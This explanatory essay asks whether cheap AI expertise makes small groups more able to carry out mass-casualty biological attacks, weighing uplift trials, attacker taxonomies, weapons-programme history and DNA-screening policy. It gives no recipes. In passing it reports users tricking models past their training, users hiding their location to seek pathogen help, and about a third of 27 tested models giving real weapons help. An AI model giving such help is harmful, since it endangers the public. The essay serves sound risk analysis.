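# The cost of an AI-assisted mass-casualty attack, and whether cheap capability changes the threat from small groups

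## What "cost" means for an attack, and who counts as a small group

A mass-casualty attack is a deliberate attack meant to kill or injure very many people. No agreed number of casualties defines one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes a rough marker from two American state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws treat a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. People with guns and explosives have passed the 50-person mark. Chemical and biological weapons could harm far more people, but building them has usually taken a state, or at least an organisation with money and trained staff.

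The computer scientist Bill Joy warned a quarter of a century ago that new technologies, including genetics, would bring destruction on this scale within reach of individuals and small groups. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, revived the warning with AI in mind in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can explain a scientific procedure, suggest why it failed and plan the next attempt, work that used to require a trained person. Whether cheaper expertise would let a few people do what once took a large organisation depends heavily on how much of the original cost was expertise.

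### The four parts of the cost

The cost of an attack here includes money, expertise, time and the risk of being caught. Money covers premises, equipment, supplies and outside services. Expertise means both knowing what to do and being able to do it. Time runs from the first plan to the attack itself, including failed attempts. The risk of being caught counts as a cost because it deters some people from starting and stops others partway.

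To some extent a group can substitute one of these for another. It can hire an expert or put a member through years of study, and every extra recruit is one more person who might talk. So if expertise became easier to get, a group could also need less money, less time or fewer recruits.

Still, AI affects the four parts very unequally. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, models the risk that a very small group starts an epidemic. Righetti includes AI help with laboratory skills and operational planning, and adds a separate scenario in which AI helps with scientific discovery. The model holds people's money and willingness to persist fixed, though Righetti notes that AI might conceivably lower the financial barrier or raise motivation. When AI helps with both laboratory work and planning, Righetti doubles the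 share of people without a doctorate in laboratory biology who would try to make a virus in a given year, from a starting point of at most three in a hundred million, and leaves the share unchanged for people who have one.

Most analysts expect AI mainly to reduce the expertise an attack requires, and even that effect is uneven. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) separates access to information from operational skill, as researchers have done since they began writing on the subject. A chatbot readily supplies information, but skill is harder to pass on because much of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice or from colleagues and find hard to write down. How much AI helps also varies across the stages of weapons development, according to the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

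*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists the price of a consumer Claude subscription as $20 or $100 a month in April 2026. That is a tiny fraction of a scientist's salary, so a group would save a lot of money if the subscription really did replace the scientist. But the subscription doesn't cover premises or equipment, and a group that can't afford those still can't, however good the AI's advice is.

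Time matters because most people give up. Righetti estimated that, among would-be attackers willing to put in six weeks of effort, about 32% would last three months, and that the share then halves with each doubling of the time: 16% at six months, 8% at a year and 4% at two years. The estimate draws on case studies of bomb plots and biological crimes, data on how terrorists prepare, and a survey of biosecurity specialists and practised forecasters, with figures on diets and gym memberships as a rough check. The people surveyed expected an even steeper decline, to about 5% at a year and 1% at two. If AI cut a year's work to three months, Righetti's curve implies that four times as many people would persist long enough, even if they were no more patient than before. It is unclear whether AI can cut the work by anything close to that much.

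AI could raise or lower a group's risk of being caught. It might help the group plan more discreetly, and a group that consults a chatbot instead of recruiting a scientist has one fewer member who might go to the police. But anyone who uses a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's computers, lets the developer see their questions, and the developer may be watching for such groups. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. The company noticed them anyway, but outsiders can't know how many others it missed.

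### Five classes of actor

In this debate, a small group is one to about five people acting without the support of a state or a large organisation. Righetti uses the same limit and calls such people "lone wolves", even when there are several. They may share an organisation's ideology as long as it does not direct them. The definition excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

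Righetti places small groups at the bottom of a scale with five classes:

| Class | People and facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5 people, none with more than an undergraduate degree; a basic home set-up | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5 people with relevant PhDs; possible access to a university facility | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of people with relevant PhDs; a moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million to $100 million |
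| Moderately capable group | A larger body of PhDs with purpose-built facilities; possible state ties | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team with state-of-the-art facilities; probable state ties | $100 million to $10 billion |

These bands are analysts' categories for how much money different kinds of actors might have to spend. They are not estimates of what an attack costs, so a non-expert with $10,000 does not necessarily have enough to carry one out. Each band spans a factor of a hundred, and the upper ones overlap, so a group with $50 million could fall into either of two classes.

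The table shows where expertise from AI would matter. The two classes of individuals have identical budgets and differ only in their training and the access that comes with it. An AI model that taught well enough could in principle move someone from the top row to the one below. Getting from there to a "somewhat capable group" takes a team, a facility and at least a million dollars, as well as knowledge. The claim that AI lets five people do the work of fifty is therefore much stronger than the claim that it makes a novice competent, and evidence that it makes novices competent is not enough to support it.

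Other analysts classify attackers differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses several of the same labels, but its novices have less than undergraduate-level knowledge of biology, and its "highly skilled individuals" have post-doctoral expertise. A biology graduate working alone, whom Righetti would count as a non-expert, fits neither description. Zhang rates attackers on six separate attributes instead of assigning them one overall class: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One of Zhang's worked examples is a radicalised graduate researcher with expertise, months to spare and almost no money. An AI tutor would add little for this person, but an AI planning assistant might add more.

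Zhang's spending tiers are also better grounded than most because they follow what plotters have actually spent. They start below $1,000, with breaks at $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. Nearly all of a set of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. That figure reflects the kind of violence small groups have usually chosen more than what a chemical or biological weapon would cost.

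Two companies can both report that their models do not help novices much and mean quite different people by "novice". Strictly, the word means a person without training or laboratory experience in the relevant science, but AI companies use it, or similar terms, more loosely. Zhang collected the descriptions in twelve developers' safety policies and found that OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Anthropic writes of people with, for example, an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Amazon writes only of "a non-subject matter expert", and some companies describe no attacker at all.

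### Uplift, chatbots and design tools

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with the internet and other existing tools alone. A model that recites facts from a textbook provides no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using "uplift" as a main label, partly because the term presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and partly because different research communities use it for different questions. Safety researchers generally use it when studying dangerous capabilities, while in studies of human performance it can mean any measurable gain in output.

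Uplift can also mislead when it is reported as a ratio. Suppose one person in a hundred could complete a task with the internet and three in a hundred could with AI. That is a threefold uplift, but 97 people would still fail. If AI raised the number from 30 to 60, the uplift would be only twofold, but 30 more people would succeed instead of two. Judging an uplift figure therefore requires knowing the starting point and whether the task was a written test, a plan or physical work in a laboratory.

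The AI systems in question are general-purpose models and biological design tools. General-purpose models include chatbots, which answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language, and agents, which are the same sort of model with planning, memory and the use of outside software added so that they can carry out many-step tasks largely on their own. Biological design tools are specialised models that predict or design proteins, genes or other biological parts. These tools have mostly been for experts. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a July 2026 briefing from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that users often have to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, write their own scripts and interpret technical results.

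The same briefing distinguishes lowering the barriers to entry, which lets more people reach existing capabilities, from raising the ceiling of harm, which gives capable people new ones. Chatbots fit best in the first category and design tools in the second, while agents are harder to classify. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a 2026 study by Lee, Worland and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found that agents based on language models can manage initial interactions with biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a human user needs. The study did not establish that an agent can enable a beginner to do design work, and Lee and colleagues call for targeted tests of design ability.

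The cost of an attack also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it, and its developer cannot withdraw it, see what people do with it or stop them from altering it. The main effect on cost is a lower risk of being caught, because nobody at the company can notice a worrying question. Many biological tools are openly available too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 of them in which only 3% had any safeguards.

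### Why the debate centres on biology

Most public argument about AI and mass-casualty attacks is about biology. Amodei worries about biology most because it could be very destructive and is difficult to defend against. A contagious disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across whole populations. Righetti chose epidemics for similar reasons, and chose small groups because they are among the actors least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to whether they succeed.

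Chemical weapons do not reproduce, so their harm does not grow as an epidemic does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that evaluations of chemical risk have received less attention than those of biological risk. Less attention is not evidence of lower risk, and findings about biological risk do not automatically apply to chemical risk.

AI-led cyberattacks have already happened at scale, but they play a smaller part in this discussion because Amodei judges them much less likely to kill people and sees a better chance that defenders can keep up. Analysts therefore tend to measure the damage in money rather than deaths. Anterola and colleagues use a worldwide baseline of about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

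### What the public evidence can support

Detailed costings of a chemical or biological attack are not public, and should not be. An itemised budget would be close to a plan, since it would list what to obtain and how much of it. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that key evidence about malicious actors, the technical bottlenecks they face and the safety tests of AI models remains confidential to prevent misuse. Governments classify much of what they know about state programmes. Researchers who tried to measure AI assistance with real weapons work could break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons, so they generally use harmless tasks that require similar skills instead.

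Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common danger thresholds for AI companies by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm from a success. AI could raise any of the three. They were able to give provisional numbers for cyberattacks, many of them their own assumptions, but concluded that the evidence for biology was too thin to support any numerical threshold.

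The remaining evidence comes from total spending, trials, and past attacks and programmes. Investigators and historians have published what some weapons programmes spent overall, and these totals can be compared with what a small group could probably afford, even if the cost of each item is unknown. Trials compare people who have AI with people who do not, but often with very few participants. The published studies listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) include one laboratory experiment with eight participants and another with ten. Past attacks and programmes are rare, but they show where well-funded groups ran into trouble, and so whether a language model could have supplied what they lacked.

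## The case that cheap expertise makes small groups far more dangerous

Killing people on a very large scale takes both motive and ability, and Amodei argues that few people have had both. Someone able to release a plague today is probably a disciplined molecular biologist with a PhD, a promising career and a lot to lose. Few such people want to kill strangers for no gain. The people who do want to, such as disturbed loners who carry out school shootings, mostly lack the training and patience. Amodei suspects that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated.

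Amodei lists some exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, an American biodefence researcher, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists among its members. Amodei argues that such cases become huge stories because they are so unusual.

AI could change this, he thinks, because anyone could rent the ability. He imagines "a genius in everyone's pocket", which would give the loner a virologist's skills without changing what the loner wants. He worries more about AI acting as technical support than about it supplying facts alone. A model could talk a person of average ability through a process lasting weeks or months, and work out what had gone wrong whenever a step failed.

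In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting, who works on biological risk at the non-profit SecureBio, gives a reason to doubt the assumption that a chatbot can't pass on tacit knowledge. Götting was shocked when a model outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Götting came to think that what people call tacit knowledge may often be scattered information that a person can connect only after years of experience, while a model can hold all of it at once.

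### Two groups with little overlap

The idea is older than Amodei's essay. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) credits it to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In its summary, the people who know how to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one have "little to no overlap".

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky writes that only a small percentage of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and that fewer still have both the expertise and the desire to do so. As an indication of scale, he cites testimony to Congress that about 30,000 people could assemble a certain kind of virus from published genetic data, but he notes that the estimate comes from a relatively worried source and that others might put the number lower.

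Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes a model that could substitute for an expert adviser, or for several. He imagines a user with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, but no deep expertise. He suggests treating a model as dangerous if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%. He presents this as a hypothesis about future models and thinks those of 2024 probably fall short.

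Amodei and Karnofsky are making much the same argument, and it has five premises:

1. Few people have the skills to make a weapon that could kill very many people.
2. The people who have those skills rarely want to kill.
3. An AI model can pass on the skills or replace them.
4. No other barrier would reliably stop someone who had that help.
5. A very large number of people can use such a model.

If all five are true, then sooner or later someone who wants to carry out a mass-casualty attack will be able to.

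There is some evidence that skilled people rarely want to kill. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. But many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to weaken the argument. Amodei replies that if attacks are hard, nearly everyone who succeeds will be capable, whatever the mix of people who want to try. He predicts that if AI removed the need for ability, many less capable people would start to carry out attacks, just as they already commit crimes that take little skill.

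Whether a model can pass on the skills is more contested, and Amodei thinks sceptics have been weakening their claims. In 2023 they said that chatbots offered nothing people couldn't find on Google. He answers that some key steps and much practical know-how were never on Google, and that models were already supplying some of this by the end of that year. Sceptics then said that models could help with theory but not with obtaining a weapon. By mid-2025, according to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas, and the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a result. He does not give the baseline likelihood. In January 2026 he wrote that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a degree in engineering or a science other than biology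 through the whole process.

Other barriers could still block such a person. Makers of custom DNA, for example, can check what customers order. But when Amodei wrote, no federal rule required American suppliers to check, and he cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order that contained a dangerous sequence. Karnofsky accepts that tight enough restrictions on materials and technologies might make these weapons infeasible even for people with expert advice. The premise that nothing else would stop an attacker therefore depends on today's controls, and governments could make it false by improving them.

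Anyone can use a chatbot, often for free, so the number of people who could get dangerous help depends largely on the developers' safeguards. Amodei concedes that users can trick any model into ignoring its training. Anthropic has added a classifier, a separate system that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons, which he considers highly robust. Some competitors have done the same, but others have not, and when Amodei was writing, companies were not required to keep their classifiers running.

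### Why one success would be enough

Hardly any chatbot users want to commit mass murder, but there are so many users that even a tiny share could make attempts common. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would attempt such an attack in a given year. If only 30,000 people had the skills to try, there would be about one attempt every 330 years. If AI put an attempt within reach of 100 million people, there would be about ten a year. Even if 99% of those attempts failed, the chance of at least one success within ten years would be about 63%.

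That result depends heavily on the failure rate. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the chance over ten years would fall to about 1%. People who hold this view would still find that alarming, because a success might kill a million people, and a 1% chance of a million deaths averages 10,000 deaths. Karnofsky similarly argues that because a pandemic can cost trillions of dollars, even expensive precautions could be worthwhile if they made one less likely.

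The same reasoning explains why Amodei fears destruction by small actors and a seizure of power by large ones. Only an actor stronger than everyone else can seize power, whereas defenders may have to stop every one of many weak attackers to prevent mass killing.

But this calculation assumes that people who gain the ability will be willing to use it. Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that they may not be. He notes that violent people tend to copy one another, and that methods of murder go in and out of fashion without any change in technology. A biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and does not fit the military fantasies that many killers have. It would also take months of work, even with a model's guidance, and most disturbed people would not have the patience.

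Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none, and some terrorists are very patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were. Even if the wish to kill as many people as possible is extremely rare, he writes, "it only has to materialize once". He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as the means become widespread, but he is concerned about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

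### A chronicler of past hype

Peter Bergen has written about terrorism for decades and has more reason than most to distrust warnings of this kind. His September essay *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Bergen, 2026) recounts how the Bush administration came to fear terrorists with weapons of mass destruction after 9/11. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 on the false belief that Saddam Hussein had such weapons and might give them to al-Qaeda. Over the next two decades, terrorists managed to produce only crude chemical weapons that were not very effective at killing people.

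Yet Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably enable terrorists to create pathogens in ways that earlier militants could not. Part of the reason is whom militant groups recruit. Bergen and Swati Pandey studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university, and that more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. These findings count against the premise that skilled people rarely want to kill. But an engineer in a militant group also closely resembles the user Amodei describes, who has a technical degree and no training in biology.

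Militants have also begun to use AI for more than propaganda. Bergen cites Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of that work involved weapons of mass destruction. Bergen also reports that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about such weapons, and that about a third gave real help with making one or planning an attack.

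Bergen's essay does not predict an imminent attack. Creating entirely new viruses still takes special laboratories and advanced science, and terrorists usually stick to simple methods that work. Bergen takes the alarm seriously this time mainly because it comes from leaders of the AI industry, whereas politicians spread the earlier one. This is the weakest part of the case, since industry leaders can have motives of their own.

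### Warnings from the companies that sell the models

Amodei has given such warnings for years, as Fortune (2026) pointed out when the essay appeared, and he is far from the only executive to do so. In December 2025 OpenAI described its model GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices "create severe biological harm", according to Transformer. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes from its 2024 safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that non-experts lack the knowledge needed for many biological threats, and that a model that filled the gaps could leave society far more exposed to "malicious amateurs". Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) relayed a warning from a Google DeepMind researcher that information used to make a vaccine can also help someone create a weapon.

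In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, remarked that the companies' own technology had helped create the threat. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organise the letter and published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026). Bergen quotes the letter's claim that AI systems now outperform virologists with PhDs on questions about laboratory procedures, but omits the next sentence, in which the signatories call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed".

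These companies may gain from such warnings, because telling the public that a product could help build a weapon also advertises how capable the product is. Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes But AI Companies Are Not Answering* raises the related problem that the companies now employ weapons specialists who do much the same work as international inspectors but answer to a board and a chief executive. Karnofsky also has a stake. His Carnegie Endowment biography discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He has since joined Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

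On the other hand, acting on the warnings costs money. Amodei says Anthropic's classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models, and he worries that competitors could save that money by switching theirs off. The state transparency laws he supports exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so they burden Anthropic but not its smaller rivals.

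Some signatories of the June letter also have no AI company to promote, including Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, and Andy Weber, who once oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes. Their signatures are limited support for Amodei's claims about chatbots, because the letter states that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, and the duty to screen would fall on the DNA industry. Kapoor could sign it without accepting any of those claims. The companies' interests are a good reason to check each premise against evidence from other sources, though they don't make the claims false.

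### Testing the premises

All five premises are factual claims, so evidence could in principle refute any of them. Righetti recommends quantifying the risk partly because doing so shows which premises experts disagree about.

The claim that a model can pass on or replace skills is the easiest to test. In the ideal experiment Karnofsky describes, determined people without expertise would get some money, basic equipment and an AI model, and try to make and release a weapon. A comparison group would try with everything except the model. Researchers can't run that experiment, so they have to use harmless tasks instead. Karnofsky also suggests having a human expert stand in for the AI and advise novices over a chat service. If the novices still failed, a model that only matched the expert would be unlikely to help them either.

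Researchers can check whether other barriers hold by placing test orders, as in the MIT study, and by examining why earlier weapons programmes failed. They can also roughly estimate how many people have the skills. Companies and governments partly control how many people can get dangerous help from a model, because they can restrict it.

Motive is much harder to study. Researchers can count attacks by people who already have the skills, but they can infer little from this about what unskilled people would do with the same ability. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge is what has stopped people.

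## The case that small groups gain little because other barriers remain

Amodei and Karnofsky treat expertise as the main thing most would-be attackers lack. Many people who study weapons programmes and terrorism think small groups also lack hands-on practice, a working organisation, and usually any reason to prefer a biological weapon to a gun. If they are right, better advice from a chatbot would bring most groups little closer to a biological attack.

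### Know-how that written instructions leave out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, has made the fullest version of this case. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she argues that developing these weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and that programmes have rarely met their goals, however much they spent. In a 2012 article, also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, she argued that a programme can fail even after gathering the right information and expertise.

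In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the belief that biological weapons are easy to make comes from nuclear policy. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to get, so officials learned to judge a threat by access to materials. They then applied the same test to biological equipment, which has ordinary civilian uses and is sold openly. She thinks they overlooked the specialized knowledge required, because what a civilian biologist knows does not readily carry over to weapons work.

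Her evidence comes largely from interviews she and a colleague held with former American and Soviet weapons workers, from technicians to managers. In the 1970s the Soviet Union staffed a new institute with leading virologists from a nearby university. Although experienced weapons scientists trained them, the virologists spent five years learning the work. American scientists, whose programme had started from nothing, told her they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

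Moving production of an existing weapon to a new site was hard too. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan whose staff received extensive protocols and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon. They could not make the weapon until a team from that institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new plant then took three years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

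Groups can also lose know-how. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), a study of how the Islamic State adopts new technology, Broekaert and Clarke report that the group's vehicle bombs got worse towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applies the same reasoning to AI. A chatbot still gives written instructions, and a user with no training can't tell which of them are wrong. Even correct instructions need adapting to local equipment and conditions. According to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her view, new tools also create problems that take new expertise to solve. Hiding also slows a group's learning. The group tends to organise itself to avoid detection, which makes it harder to share knowledge, and the mere prospect of an inspection or a police raid has led past programmes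 to stop work, move their equipment or destroy documents.

A former Soviet weapons scientist once told an interviewer that terrorists could easily make a weapon of the kind he knew. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage. At each stage he thought of more knowledge or another specialist the terrorists would need, until he decided it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. Experts' quick estimates of what a novice could do with a chatbot may be too high because they overlook similar requirements.

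Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject this argument. They think safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Part of their evidence is the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes do skilled chemical work outside any large programme. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on living organisms behaving unpredictably, so the case is more relevant to chemical weapons than to biological ones.

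Her evidence is also limited because it comes mostly from state programmes that ended decades ago, and states wanted weapons that an army could produce in quantity and rely on. A small group might settle for much less. A model that answers follow-up questions for months is more useful than a fixed protocol like the documents sent to Kazakhstan, and less useful than the designers who followed them, but we can't tell from this history how close it comes to the designers.

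Analysts also disagree about the long-term trend. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons have been falling sharply for nearly a century. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that people have said this about each new technology since the 1980s, including DNA synthesis and gene editing. If the cost has fallen that far, the scarcity of successful attacks suggests that cost was not the only barrier.

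### What the early chatbot studies measured

In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the public evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time posed no immediate risk. They found that much of the research was speculative or used methods too weak to justify the public alarm.

Four studies of chatbots were available. In a 2023 exercise, about a dozen students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The researchers reported that the models could put such weapons within reach of untrained people, but they had not compared the students with anyone using only the internet. RAND made that comparison with 45 participants, and OpenAI with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates. Neither found a statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor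 uplift" from its model Claude 3 but did not publish the number of participants.

These results gave little support to either side. A small trial can easily miss a real effect, and all four studies tested information and planning rather than laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues acknowledged that future models might be more dangerous. They knew of no study that had tested whether better information led to success at the later stages, so they asked researchers to examine every step from harmful intent to release.

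Their verdict on the models was out of date within months. By April 2025 OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching its "high risk" level, according to the essay *how to solve ai biosecurity*. In May Anthropic published trials in which people using Claude Opus 4 performed 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Their complaint about method has held up better. In early 2026 the non-profit Active Site published a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, and a mid-2025 model gave them no significant advantage over the internet, according to Transformer. Chatbots were by then clearly better than a search engine at supplying information, but the trial did not show that this information improved laboratory skill.

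### Why terrorists keep to simple weapons

A group that could make a biological weapon might still not want one. In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian describe most terrorist groups as conservative, short of resources and under constant pressure. A failed experiment wastes money and can expose a whole network to the police. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the past decade because they work well enough. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with lower-level attackers becoming modestly more competent.

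Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin reach a similar conclusion in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. They assess a new technology by what it can do, how easily terrorists can get and use it, and how it would affect both its victims and the public. Chatbots do very well on the second criterion because they are cheap and easy to use. But a novel chemical or biological weapon would probably still take great skill. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into such research in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to show a serious capability. Glazzard and colleagues concede that nobody has empirically tested the frameworks behind their assessment.

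Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals with long laboratory experience, who added that biological weapons are bad weapons. Olvera explains in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that attackers can't control when or where a disease spreads, or protect their own side without giving themselves away. AI also makes conventional attacks easier to plan, so even if it makes a biological attack cheaper, it may not make one more attractive relative to the alternatives.

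That reasoning applies to people who want something specific, such as a change of government or the loyalty of a population. Byman and Subrahmanian make an exception for cults and for nihilists who want mass death for its own sake. The FBI now has a category of "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society and want it to collapse. They have no supporters to lose and might not be deterred by a weapon that nobody can control. They resemble the loners Amodei fears most, so the preference for simple weapons is least reassuring in their case.

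Such people would still have to carry out the attack. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and they think AI cannot fix these problems. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies agrees with the sceptics that terrorists' use of AI will most likely lead to better conventional attacks. But he argues that technical incompetence and bad logistics are major causes of failure, and that better access to information can overcome both. If he is right, AI would reduce some of the practical barriers as well as the scientific ones, though it seems unlikely to do much for attackers who panic.

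The Islamic State's record suggests that AI adoption would be gradual. Broekaert and Clarke found that its supporters usually try a new technology before the organisation endorses it. Supporters were making propaganda images with AI by about 2023, and in 2024 they argued over whether their religion allowed an AI-generated newsreader. In June 2025 a magazine from the group's Afghan branch told readers that using AI was a personal religious duty, then retracted the claim. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI has so far mostly sped up what the group was already doing. They found some supporters discussing AI for attacks, but no proof that these discussions had led to any attacks.

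A slow start can be misleading, though. Broekaert and Clarke write that clumsy experiments typically give way to refinement and then to a sharp rise in effective use. They quote the terrorism analyst Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, who admitted dismissing early warnings about drones. Analysts had imagined militants trying to copy American military aircraft, but the Islamic State adapted small drones instead. Broekaert and Clarke class a mass-casualty attack planned with AI as a "Gray Swan", an unlikely but foreseeable event that would do enormous harm.

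Some sceptics question the attention such an attack gets more than whether it is possible. Glazzard and colleagues recall that President Obama warned in 2009 of al-Qaeda's desire to launch cyberattacks. Nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and in the meantime terrorists have killed people with knives and vehicles.

*Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) similarly argues that imagined AI plagues distract American officials from weapons that already exist, such as the chemical agent Russia is using in Ukraine. The Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has barely changed in 20 years, and in 2024 the US government stopped funding a University of Maryland database on attempts by non-state groups to get such weapons. Arnold and Mauroni accept that the concerns about AI may be valid, but want a proper threat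 assessment before those concerns take priority over existing threats. That is reasonable, although the assessment would have to rely on very few past cases.

### Skilled people who never attack

The simplest sceptical argument is that if skill were the only barrier to a biological catastrophe, someone with advanced training in biology should have caused one by now. According to Transformer, more people have such training today than 25 years ago, with nearly 10,000 new American doctorates a year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis told Transformer that having the skills to use a biological weapon doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use one.

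This is good evidence that skill alone is not enough, but much weaker evidence that spreading the skill would be safe. As Amodei argues, the people who have it now are a selected group. They tend to be patient and to have careers worth keeping, which need not be true of people who get the skill from a chatbot.

The record is also less informative than it looks, even if both groups are equally peaceful. Suppose 10,000 people had earned these doctorates every year for 25 years, all of them had the necessary skills, and none had attempted a mass-casualty attack. Their years since graduation would add up to a little over three million. At the rate in the earlier illustration, one attempt a year for every ten million people, they would be expected to make about 0.3 attempts in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 70%. But the same rate would produce ten attempts a year if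 100 million people had the ability.

Sceptics could fairly answer that the count should also include skilled people in other countries and those who trained earlier. With ten times as many years to count, we would expect about three attempts, and a record of none would be surprising. But a wider count also includes more of the exceptions, such as Bruce Ivins and the scientists of Aum Shinrikyo. And most of the ten attempts a year might fail, for the reasons Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives.

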